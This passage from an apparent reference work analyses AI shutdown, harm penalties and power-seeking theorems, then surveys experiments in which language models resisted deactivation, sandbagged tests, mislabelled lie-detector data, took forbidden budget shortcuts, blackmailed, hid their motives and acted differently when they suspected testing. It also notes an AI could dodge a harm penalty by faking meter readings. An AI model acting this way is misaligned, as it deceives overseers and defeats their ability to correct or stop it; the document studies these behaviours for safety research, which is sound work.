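The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the 20% who are allergic to it. 80% of patients survive with either treatment, so an agent that maximises expected survival is indifferent between them.

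The difference lies in who dies. Nobody who dies after treatment 1 would have lived without it. But half of the patients with the allergy would have recovered untreated, so treatment 2 kills 10% of patients who would otherwise have lived. Richens and colleagues therefore replace the utility U with a harm-penalised utility,

U − λh,

where h is the harm and λ, the harm aversion, sets how heavily it counts.

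| Choice | Recovery rate | Expected harm | Expected harm-penalised utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 − 0.1λ |

Any λ above zero makes the agent choose treatment 1, as doctors would. If treatment 1 were unavailable, the agent would give treatment 2 when λ was below 3, and otherwise leave the patient untreated.

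A harm penalty can reduce expected harm substantially with little loss of benefit. Richens and colleagues applied theirs to trial data on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. By choosing a dose slightly below the most effective one, a doctor could reduce expected harm by 90% while giving up 2% of the drug's effect.

### When a large enough gain outweighs the penalty

The penalty has less effect when an agent can gain a lot. In another example from *Counterfactual harm*, Alice has invested $80, with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that is certain to add $10, or cancel the investment and return her $80. The default is to leave the investment unchanged.

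Multiplying by 20 raises the average return to $2,000, but if Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000. The expected harm is about $158. The gamble scores 2,000 − 158λ and the harmless trade scores 110, so the assistant gambles whenever λ is below about 11.9. It therefore still gambles at λ = 10, even though it then counts a dollar of harm as heavily as 11 dollars of benefit.

Risk aversion, which Forethought recommends to make AIs willing to accept payment, does not solve this problem. Richens and colleagues consider an assistant that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average return. Whatever the multiple, the assistant never chooses the free $10. It either changes the size of the investment or cancels it, because it treats ordinary market swings as if it had caused them.

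The same weakness appears in the takeover condition. In the earlier example, where success was worth 100 and peace 40, a harm penalty of 60 raised C to 65 and kept the AI peaceful whatever its chance of success. If success is worth 200, the AI attempts a takeover whenever its chance of success is above 52.5%. If success is still worth 100 but the AI sees only a 10% chance that its attempt would hurt anyone, the expected penalty shrinks to 6 and the threshold falls to 51%.

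Developers could choose a penalty larger than anything the AI could gain, as Saklakov does when he defines an aligned AI, but they would need to know the largest possible gain. A penalty large enough for an AI that runs one factory might be far too small once the same AI can launch self-reproducing space probes, unless its utility has an upper limit.

### Harm that the penalty does not recognise

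Like Carlsmith's inhibitions, a harm penalty fails if the AI finds a way to hurt people that the penalty doesn't cover. If the grid developers used electricity meter data to penalise the agent for every household that lost power, the agent could avoid the penalty by making the meters report that the power was on.

A more careful definition of harm still depends on the default action. Suppose an AI expects a rival AI to seize everyone's property next week. If the first AI seizes the property today, people are no worse off than they would have been, so by the basic definition it causes no harm. Richens and colleagues discuss a similar case in which Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. They resolve it by ignoring the effect of Alice's theft on Eve, which gives the intuitive answer that Alice harmed Bob.

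But ignoring such effects gives the wrong answer in another of their examples, where Eve is about to torture Bob to death and Alice can only spare him the torture by shooting him first. What Eve would have done matters a great deal here. The two cases can have the same causal structure, so the designer has to decide which effects count in each. An AI that made this decision for itself might choose whichever answer allowed the action it already preferred.

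A penalty for harm can also miss deaths from inaction, because it compares what the AI does with a default action. If the default is to do nothing, a bystander who lets a patient die has caused no harm, although a doctor with a duty to treat the patient may have. An AI in charge of hospitals or food supplies could let people die without penalty if its developers chose the wrong default.

The computer scientists Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a rival definition of harm that does not depend on a default action. Under their definition, an action is harmful if it causes a result below a default level of utility and another available action would have led to a better result. Richens and colleagues object that this makes treatment 1 harmful, because some patients who die after it would have survived treatment 2. Beckers and colleagues object that, under the definition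 Richens and colleagues use, a default action can never count as harmful, however badly it turns out. Richens and colleagues reply that an action is harmless only compared with itself, and that a different question calls for a different default.

They do prove one general advantage of their approach. An action is needlessly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. An agent that maximises harm-penalised utility never chooses such an action in any environment. An agent whose objective depends only on actions and results, and not on what would have happened otherwise, will choose one in some changed environment, even if its developers retrain it there. The proof assumes that the person affected cares enough about results, not only about which action the agent takes.

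The guarantee requires an accurate causal model of the world and the right utility function for the people affected. This brings back the problem of the grid agent, because somebody has to specify what makes people worse off. The guarantee also permits terrible actions that are not needlessly harmful. If seizing the world's resources has higher expected utility than any other option, no alternative is at least as good on that measure, so the seizure does not count as needless.

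### Giving one rule absolute priority

If a large enough gain can outweigh any finite penalty, developers could instead give the AI preferences under which no gain outweighs the harm. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* makes this argument about shutdown. Suppose a robot receives a bonus of 15 for obeying a shutdown instruction and 10 for each task it completes. It obeys when one task is left, but disobeys when three are left, because evading shutdown is then worth 30. To guarantee obedience, the bonus would have to grow with the number of tasks, which has no fixed limit.

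An infinite bonus for obeying would not work either. The robot would value obeying and doing its permitted work well at infinity plus 8, and obeying and doing it badly at infinity plus 3. These values are equal, so the robot would obey but have no reason to do its work well.

The paper's solution is a lexicographic utility, the kind of non-Archimedean utility its title refers to. The robot ranks options first by whether they obey the instruction, and considers the value of its tasks only to break ties. If each option is written as a pair, with obedience first and task value second, then (1, 0) ranks above (0, 1000), so no number of tasks can justify disobedience. Among obedient options, (1, 8) ranks above (1, 3), so the robot still tries to do its tasks well.

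The robot must give top priority to following the human's instruction, because a robot that always preferred to be off would try to cause its own shutdown, and one that always preferred to be on would resist it. The paper warns that a robot might learn the wrong rule from examples of human preferences, particularly if the examples left out what the human had asked for. It therefore recommends building this priority into the robot and letting it learn only the value of its tasks.

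### When any risk at all is too much

Absolute priority works much less well for a rule against harm. The paper itself notes that driving a car always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot with a strict rule against killing might refuse to drive out for coffee. The size of the risk makes no difference. If staying at home has no chance of killing anyone and driving has a one-in-a-billion chance, the robot stays at home, even if the trip would deliver medicine that would cure a painful disease.

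Almost every action slightly changes the chance that somebody dies. Exact ties between actions would be very rare, so the robot would hardly ever consider its second goal. It would keep reducing the risk of death by ever smaller amounts. If taking control of the world's roads, kitchens and hospitals reduced that risk by one in a billion, the rule would favour a takeover.

Using counterfactual harm at the top rank avoids that result, because only harm caused by the robot's own actions would count. But the default action causes no harm by definition, while nearly every other action carries some risk of it. The robot would therefore always take the default action, which would make it safe but useless.

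Developers could tell a robot to ignore any risk below, say, one in a million, but small risks add up. A robot that took a million independent actions, each with a 0.9 in a million chance of killing someone, would have about a 59% chance of killing at least one person without ever breaking the rule. Developers could instead limit the total risk over the robot's lifetime, but then they would have to decide how much risk its work justified, and giving safety absolute priority was meant to rule out that trade-off.

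Shutdown is an easier case because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a qualified pilot ready to take over from an aeroplane's autopilot. But the paper's model assumes that the robot can choose with certainty to obey. If the robot instead had to maximise the probability that its off switch worked, it might spend unlimited effort guarding the switch against ever less likely accidents.

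### Imitating priority with finite weights

A finite penalty can work like an absolute priority if the AI's other rewards have a known limit. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses this to design an AI for a version of the off-switch game. The AI's utility is a weighted sum of five terms, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The task term always lies between −B and B, and the weights are far enough apart that no gain on lower terms can make up for a loss on a higher one.

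Suppose B = 10 and the weights are 100, 80, 60, 50 and 1. Waiting for approval scores 1 and acting without it scores −1, so at a weight of 100, acting without approval lowers the AI's total score by 200. It could gain at most 190 by doing so: 120 from truthfulness, 50 from avoiding irreversible effects and 20 from the task. It therefore waits, however attractive the task is. This also avoids the problem that Garber and colleagues found, in which an AI may do better by bypassing its user when it knows something she doesn't.

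Tiny risks also make the weights hard to set. To deter every irreversible effect, the weight on the penalty for such effects must be more than 2B/c times the weight on the task, where c is the smallest effect that the penalty registers. If B = 10, this ratio must exceed 40 when c = 0.5 and 20,000 when c = 0.001. If effects can be arbitrarily small, no finite weight is enough. A designer must therefore either leave some small harms undeterred or make the AI so cautious that it neglects the task.

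Real systems would learn these terms imperfectly. Nayebi proves that the chance of a safety failure in a single decision is then at most a constant times a measure of the AI's errors in modelling its utility and planning. With the example weights and c = 0.5, the constant is 0.32, so if the error is 0.1, the chance of failure could be as high as 3.2%. That risk might be acceptable for an assistant that books hotels, but not for an AI that could end human control with a single decision.

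## Utility functions drawn at random and the theorems on power-seeking

Each model so far predicts what an AI with a particular goal, such as making paperclips or preventing power cuts, would do. These models do not show how many possible goals would lead to the same behaviour. Turner and colleagues approached this question in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, by proving theorems about every possible reward function in a given environment. Most later theorems on power-seeking build on this paper.

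### Rewards, policies and power

A Markov decision process is a standard model of an agent that acts over time. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability that each action in each state will lead to each possible next state. These probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached its present state. A reward function gives every state a number, which the agent receives whenever it visits that state. Later rewards count for less, according to the discount factor γ. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total discounted reward.

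Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the reward function. In Pac-Man, for example, the usual reward is the score, but a designer could instead reward sitting in a particular corner of the maze. Whatever the reward, a player caught by a ghost enters a "game over" state permanently. Turner and colleagues likewise treat shutdown as a state the agent never leaves.

They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

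power of s = (1−γ)/γ × average of (V(s) − R(s)).

V(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect, starting in state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there and cannot affect it. The factor (1−γ)/γ turns the remaining total into an average per step, so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the reward of every state is an independent random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down can only stay in one state, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can settle in the better of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4.

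This definition of power does not guarantee that optimal agents seek it. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues describe, going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going north-east leads to a state with power 2/3. Going north gives access to every end state that going north-east does, plus one more. But it is a detour for most reward functions, and is optimal with probability only 1/3.

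### Why most reward functions favour staying on

Suppose an AI can either shut down or keep running and settle permanently in state A or state B. It cares only about its long-run average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1. If shutdown has a reward of 5, A has 3 and B has 1, the AI shuts down. If we swap the rewards of shutdown and A, it keeps running and settles in A.

Every reward function that favours shutdown has a partner like this, and no two share a partner, so the reward functions that favour shutdown cannot outnumber those that favour running. Of the six ways to assign 5, 3 and 1 to the three states, two give the 5 to shutdown and four give it to A or B.

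Turner and colleagues call the set of all such rearrangements an orbit. When they say that "most" reward functions favour running, they mean that in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements strictly favour running as strictly favour shutdown. This guarantees only that running is at least as good as shutdown in at least half of each orbit. Readers often take "most" to mean nearly all, as Saklakov does when he claims that almost all reward functions favour takeover.

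The share of each orbit that favours staying on can be larger when staying on gives the AI more options. *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, a forum post by Turner, gives a scaling law for this. If the options after staying on contain n separate copies of the options after shutdown, staying on is optimal for at least n/(n+1) of each orbit. For example, with 2 possible end states after shutdown and 51 after staying on, the larger set contains 25 copies of the smaller, so staying on is optimal for at least 25/26 of each orbit, or about 96%. Turner argues that the real world offers trillions of things to do while staying on, so nearly every rearrangement would favour it.

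The argument for avoiding shutdown also applies to any other single end state. Turner and colleagues point out that most reward functions give a robot no reason to stay forever in the exact centre of a room. Likewise, most give an AI no reason to settle in one particular future in which it rules the world. Shutdown differs because the AI cannot leave it, so an AI that wants to end up anywhere else has to avoid it.

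### What happens when avoiding shutdown is costly

The following example is original to this reference. An AI can either accept shutdown, or avoid it and then choose the best of n end states. The values of shutdown and of the n end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the n + 1 outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so the AI avoids shutdown with probability n/(n+1), which is 2/3 for n = 2.

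Now suppose the values are uniform between 0 and 1, and avoiding shutdown costs the AI c. If its best end state is worth m, it avoids shutdown when shutdown is worth less than m − c. This has probability m − c, or zero if m is below c. Averaging over m gives

probability of avoiding shutdown = (1 − c) − (1 − cⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1).

With n = 2 and c = 0.2, this is 0.8 − 0.992/3, or about 0.47. So if avoiding shutdown lowers utility by one fifth of the range of possible values, the AI is slightly more likely to accept shutdown than to avoid it.

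| End states available | No cost | Cost of 0.2 | Cost of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.49 |

The probability that the AI avoids shutdown never exceeds 1 − c, however many end states there are. If avoiding shutdown lowers utility by c = 0.2, even an AI with a trillion options accepts shutdown at least 20% of the time, because the utility of shutdown is sometimes within 0.2 of the highest possible.

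Discounting weakens the effect too. Suppose avoiding shutdown carries no penalty, but the AI must spend one step in an intermediate state, whose reward is also random, before reaching its chosen end state. It then avoids shutdown with probability (1−γ)/2 + γn/(n+1). At γ = 0.5 this is 0.58 for n = 2 and stays below 0.75 for any n. At γ = 0 it is one half, because the AI considers only the next state's reward.

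Sienicki and Sienicki state the general principle in their October 2026 analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe. If an agent gains new options and keeps every old one at the same value, the best result it can achieve stays the same or improves, though the agent may fail to use the new options well. But acquiring resources in practice takes time, changes the environment and may provoke opposition. If an AI's best plan is worth 10, and extra computers would allow a plan worth 12 but obtaining them would reduce the total by 3, the AI does better without them.

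### What counts as one option?

The scaling law also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Splitting both shutdown and its alternatives into finer states may not change the ratio between them, but splitting only one will change it. A commenter on Turner's post made this point, and Turner agreed and said the work was only the start of a theory of which changes are harmless.

Thorstad turns the point into an objection in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Suppose a designer replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, that the AI can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the paper's example, with 900 dream states and 100 end states outside, an AI with random values would choose Dreamland 90% of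 the time.

A defender could reply that a sophisticated AI would see that the dream states are all much alike and value them similarly. But then the number of states no longer determines what the AI prefers, and the trillions of things it could do by staying on may also be much alike. If the defender instead accepts the result, Dreamland gives designers a simple way to make AIs harmless. Thorstad's argument is a strong objection to counting states without considering what they contain. It does not show that a real AI would find Dreamland attractive, and an AI that wanted paperclips would have no reason to go there.

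### Tarsney's more general version

Tarsney tried to identify what is true in the claim that power is useful for most goals, without assuming that an AI maximises a discounted sum of rewards. He models an agent that moves through a decision tree, where some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome, and the agent chooses a strategy that maximises its expected utility.

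The agent's utility function is random in a sense that combines three conditions: swapping the utilities of any two outcomes leaves the probability of a utility function unchanged, no range of utility functions is ruled out in advance, and the agent is certain to care about something. Tarsney then asks which positions in the tree a random agent would choose. He calls a goal weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose a position that serves the goal better as one that serves it worse, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the better position, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

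In Tarsney's sense, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. The result depends on what "wider" means.

| What the more powerful position offers | Kind of convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other position offers, and more | Strict |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to adjust each one in any direction | Absolute |
| A copy of the other's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and more | Weak |
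| A relabelled copy, with room to adjust each lottery in any direction | Strict |

Survival roughly fits the first row. A destroyed agent is left with a single lottery, and it could have had much the same one by surviving and doing nothing. Money, energy and computing power come closer to the second row, since they help with almost any aim. An agent will also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get them.

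The third row gives only weak convergence because extra options can be useless. Suppose one path gives outcomes X, Y and Z probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while the other offers a choice between a lottery with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and a lottery with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. An agent that prefers X to Y takes the first path, and an agent that prefers Y to X takes the second. A random agent is equally likely to take either path, even though the second offers more choice.

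Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so the definitions in the first two rows can rarely rank them. The relabelled versions can rank more choices, but all four definitions leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that no definition could rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents would do. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can give any one outcome a probability of 1/4 and leave the other nine equally likely.

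An agent that is satisfied with every outcome but one gets an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 11/12 in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 1/9 in the first and 1/4 in the second. Which position gives more useful power therefore depends on whether many outcomes or only a few would satisfy the agent, and random utility functions could be mostly of either kind.

The positive results are more informative about an AI with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every expected-utility maximiser would value such power highly, unless it already expected to do very well or had to give up a great deal to try. Tarsney thinks the results may predict very little in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

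He leaves open how often a random agent would seek power with a limited chance of success, but the worked example gives an answer. Suppose an attempt to avoid shutdown succeeds with probability q, and failure leaves the AI with the worst possible value, 0. If the attempt has no other downside, the AI makes it with probability qn/(n+1), which is 1/3 for q = 0.5 and n = 2. With very many end states, the probability is about q, or about q − c if the attempt also reduces expected value by c (30% for q = 0.5 and c = 0.2). So a random AI with a low chance of success usually doesn't make the attempt, even when it has an enormous number of options.

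### From avoiding shutdown to causing a catastrophe

In Turner and colleagues' theorem, avoiding shutdown means only moving to some other state, as a Pac-Man player does by dodging a ghost. They conjecture that very patient agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers other agents.

Thorstad argues that a prediction of catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Under this claim, many kinds of intelligent agent would probably pursue some goal so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power. People find money useful for many purposes, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, and fewer still want to rule the world.

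Keeping options open can even favour restraint. Turner and colleagues note that most reward functions give a robot a reason not to break a vase straight away, because it could never undo the damage. Thorstad, following Gallow, adds that disempowering humanity might reduce an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. This is a weak safeguard, since an AI might gain far more options from the resources people control than it would lose.

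One agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they will all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggests. Each friend then has absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not give way, and a misaligned AI is usually assumed to meet both conditions.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad narrows the question to whether an AI would resist shutdown when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe and people had asked it to stop. Staying on may help with one of the AI's goals but damage others, so predicting that it would resist again requires assuming that it gives human welfare little or no weight compared with its other goals.

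The point about conflicting goals is a stronger objection to the informal argument about drives than to the theorem, because a reward function already covers everything an agent cares about. But most reward functions drawn at random give human welfare no special importance. Anyone who uses the theorem to predict a catastrophe therefore assumes that the AI's goals will also give it none, and Thorstad wants them to defend that assumption.

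In another of his examples, a man can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Helping has the highest true moral value, but it comes out highest in only a quarter of the ways of rearranging the four values among the acts. That does not mean a reasonably decent man has a 75% chance of harming her.

### Are the goals of trained AIs anything like random?

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers try to choose good reward functions, and that people are more likely to specify some rearrangements than others. They reply that it may still be hard to find a reward function without bad incentives to seek power. They also say that their results do not prove that superintelligent AIs will seek power.

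Many rearrangements are goals that would be hard to write down. A developer might reward a robot for the amount of coffee in a cup, whatever else is happening in the room. After an arbitrary rearrangement, the reward for a full cup might be high when the door is open and low when the door is shut. Turner concedes in his post that rearrangements of a reward built from simple features may be impossible to express in those features. The share of an orbit that favours power is therefore a poor estimate of the share of practical reward functions that do.

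Training might still leave an AI's goals partly undetermined. Thorstad discusses a 2023 theorem by the AI researchers Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that an AI is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have produced optimal behaviour in the states it met during training. Those reward functions can assign any values to states the AI did not meet in training. If one of them favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping the values of shutdown and a state to which the AI can keep returning gives a reward function that favours staying on, provided γ is close enough to 1. When there are many such states, the AI is very likely to avoid shutdown.

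Thorstad objects that training teaches an AI about kinds of situation as well as individual ones. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one. Krakovna and Kramar's assumption would make stealing it at least as likely as walking away. Modern AI systems also generalise from similar cases, so the assumption of equal probability is implausible for them. However, they do not always generalise as their developers would like.

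Thorstad accepts that AIs may well be somewhat misaligned, but says a further argument is needed to show that the misalignment would be severe enough to cause a catastrophe. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned without being dangerous. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad describes asking OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and explained why this would be wrong. This is good evidence that the model understood the moral problem, but much weaker evidence of how an AI would act if it had the opportunity.

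Turner has since become one of the critics. In a note added to the scaling-law post in May 2023, he calls it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He argues that real systems do not follow optimal policies, and that a reward function mainly determines how training adjusts the network rather than being a goal that the AI adopts. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, a co-author of the original paper, also extended the theory beyond optimal policies. They speculate that changing the reward changes the goals an AI learns, and that most settings of the reward would therefore still produce agents that seek power. Thorstad replies that this conjecture goes well beyond what they have proved.

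Tarsney points out that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. There is therefore reason for concern if training has a substantial chance of producing a dangerous goal, even if many possible goals are safe. He does not claim that the goals of future AIs will be random, and says that they may turn out to be reliably safe.

A last calculation, also original to this reference, separates the two issues. Suppose training gives an AI a goal that makes it accept shutdown with probability 1 − ε, and an effectively random goal with probability ε. If avoiding shutdown does not itself reduce utility, the AI avoids it with probability εn/(n+1).

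| Chance that training fails (ε) | 2 end states | A million end states |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 10% | 6.7% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.1% |

Increasing the number of end states from two to a million raises the risk by only half, while more reliable training can reduce it a hundredfold or more. The power-seeking theorems are about n, but Thorstad and those who fear a catastrophe disagree mainly about ε and how much harm an AI with the wrong goal would do.

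## Language models in simulated shutdown and cost-cutting tests

The mathematical models describe what an AI would do if it maximised expected utility. Researchers have begun to check whether language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, behave this way. Some give a language model a simulated job and watch whether it resists a decision that would shut it down. Others offer it thousands of small choices and test whether one utility function could explain its answers. The experiments described here test separate parts of the takeover condition, such as how strongly the AI prefers not to be shut down, and none gives a model a real chance to seize power.

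### Handing an AI a decision about itself

*SurvAIval*, a set of tests from Carnegie Mellon University, makes the AI responsible for a decision that affects it. In one scenario, an agent in a hospital pharmacy has to report a safety problem with its own dose checks, and the report will lead to the agent's permanent deactivation. The simulated human leaves the decision to the agent and then stays silent.

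The researchers ran 142 scenarios on 15 models from six developers, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. A separate model, GPT-4.1-mini, played the human and wrote the results of the agent's actions. Another model scored each run from 0 to 3. Any score above 0 counted as self-preservation, even if the agent only protested and then complied. The researchers also used fixed rules to check the record of the agent's actions for whether the required step had happened.

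Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of the 6,944 runs, and in 70% of those cases the required step never happened. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had the next lowest rates after Gemini 4 Argon, and they resisted by arguing or stalling, never covertly. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 61%, so newer models were not always more compliant. But in 43% of its cases, Haiku handed the decision back to the human. The researchers count this as delay, though they accept that it can be reasonable.

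Agents resisted most often when they had to give up access or computing power, doing so in 69% of runs. Their rate of resistance to shutdown, the focus of most earlier studies, ranked near the middle of the nine types of decision.

### Eight pressures, lowered one at a time

For 12 of the scenarios, the researchers wrote one version in which eight pressures favoured self-preservation and eight variants that each lowered one pressure. When every pressure was high, agents showed self-preservation in 30% of runs and blocked the required step in 24%. They cited their own fate in only 10% of runs and their task in 12%. In the remaining cases they gave other reasons, such as the needs of people who depended on them.

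The table shows how many percentage points each figure changed when one pressure was lower.

| Pressure | High setting | Lowered setting | Step blocked (24%) | Own fate cited (10%) | Task cited (12%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Permanent deletion | Restricted operation, data kept | −12 | −7 | 0 |
| Stochasticity | Backup has about a 30% chance of covering the work | Backup covers the work | −8 | 0 | −6 |
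| Action route | Agent must carry out the step | Step happens unless the agent blocks it | −8 | +9 | −3 |
| Autonomy | Agent gets only a goal | Human asks for the first checks one by one | −7 | 0 | −6 |
| Principal risk acceptance | Human accepts the harm to others | Human puts people at risk first | −7 | +1 | −6 |
| Realism | Plain description | Exaggerated disaster | −6 | −1 | −4 |
| AI value | No alternative comes close | A better successor is ready | −5 | −1 | −3 |
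| Social cost | Nobody will see what the agent did | An outside reviewer gets the full log | −4 | 0 | −3 |

The first two rows fit the theory well. Lowering the stakes reduces what an agent loses by being shut down, and agents then cited their own fate much less often but their task just as often. A reliable backup had the opposite effect. The agents' stated reasons followed Bostrom's distinction between valuing survival for its own sake and valuing it as a means.

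Other rows fit less well. An agent that cared only about its task should step aside for a better successor, and the prospect of an outside review should make resistance less attractive. Neither a better successor nor the prospect of review had a statistically significant effect on how often agents blocked the step, though with about 500 runs per condition, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. There were also large differences between models that the averages don't show. Lowering the stakes cut the blocking rate of Claude Haiku 5.5 by 39 points, while none of the eight changes had much effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

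Agents objected more often when the step would happen by default than when they had to carry it out, but they stopped it less often. This suggests designing shutdowns, as a precaution, so that they don't need the AI's help. An AI whose help is needed can more easily prevent the shutdown, even just by delaying its part.

An agent's stated reason may not be its real one. The researchers could read the reasoning that one model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote before replying. In 35 of its 79 cases of self-preservation, this reasoning was mainly about its own survival, but the model told the human so in only 17 of those 35.

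### Scenarios that differ in who bears the cost

Four sets of matched scenarios give better evidence about motives than the agents' explanations do. The agent faces the same decision in every scenario in a set, but who or what would be harmed varies.

| Decision | Self-preservation rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Label transcripts honestly to train a lie detector | 21% if it will monitor the agent | 7% if it will monitor another agent or a person |
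| Answer a knowledge test properly | 24% if a high score leads to the agent's deletion | 5% if the score changes nothing |
| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | 54% if the memory holds a clinic's only copy of its notes | 10% if it holds no such notes |
| Apply a cost-cutting rule | 64% if the rule removes an ordinary tool | 51% if the rule removes the agent |

In the first two comparisons, agents misbehaved three to five times as often when honest work would hurt them. This is fairly strong evidence that the consequences for the agents affect their choices. It does not show that they want to survive, because a model playing the part of a threatened AI might respond the same way.

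The other two comparisons point to different motives. Agents were far more reluctant to delete their memory when a clinic would lose its notes, although telling the human about the notes would have been enough to save them. In the cost-cutting scenario, an operations agent had to mark which services to keep, and one service did not qualify under the rule. Agents protected that service at least as often when it was an ordinary tool as when it was the agent itself. The 13-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), so the researchers do not claim that agents care more about tools than about themselves.

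In the comparison, the agent resisted when the rule removed the tool, even though it had nothing of its own to lose. The 51% figure could therefore reflect a dislike of removing any useful service rather than a survival instinct, and explaining it does not require the shutdown model's term for lost future reward.

### When the honest route is blocked

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In one task, the agent had to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget, and the shortcut was to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took one.

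Blocking the approved procedure had by far the largest effect, raising the rate from 1.9% to 17.6%. Telling the model that success was critical did not change the rate, and adding a threat to the model's existence lowered it by half a percentage point.

An expected-utility model can explain most of this pattern. Let V be the value of finishing the task, and suppose that the approved procedure works 96% of the time, close to the rate in the experiment when it was available. A shortcut that always works then adds only 0.04V. Making the task more important raises V, but this raises the value of the approved procedure almost as much as that of the shortcut. If the approved procedure is blocked, the value of the peaceful alternative (A in the takeover condition) falls sharply, and the shortcut adds the whole of V, 25 times as much as before.

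Models took a permitted shortcut in about 8% of runs when it helped with the task, and in under 1% when it did not. Even when the honest route was blocked, they left the task unfinished far more often than they broke the rules. Facing the same budget shortfall, GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn that the size of the effect may depend on how they blocked the honest route in each task.

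In its 2025 experiments on "agentic misalignment", Anthropic placed models in fictional companies. *SurvAIval* reports that a threat of replacement was enough to produce misaligned actions, and so was a conflict between the model's goal and the company's new direction, which led models to leak confidential documents. An AI may therefore act against its employer without facing shutdown, since the takeover condition is met if obeying would serve the AI's goal badly.

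### Do models behave differently when they suspect a test?

Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that Anthropic's scenario was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. Anthropic did not assign these beliefs at random, so something else about the runs may explain part of the gap. Still, such a large difference makes it risky to assume that a model that behaves well in a test will also do so in real use. An AI waiting for a better moment to act would also behave well whenever it suspected a test.

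Test awareness seems to matter less in *SurvAIval*. In at least 95% of runs, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, yet they showed self-preservation in 29% and 48% of runs, respectively. Telling agents that they were being evaluated lowered the self-preservation rate only from 68% to 60%. In *Instrumental Choices*, models mentioned a possible test in 11 of 1,680 runs, though test awareness can go unmentioned.

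Artificial scenarios can also produce misbehaviour that would not occur elsewhere. Qwen3.8-27B kept referring to the goal in its instructions and often planned to hide its actions. The researchers think this looks more like acting out a role than self-protection. The simulated human stayed silent where a real employer might have objected. Some agents may also have failed at a step because they were not capable enough.

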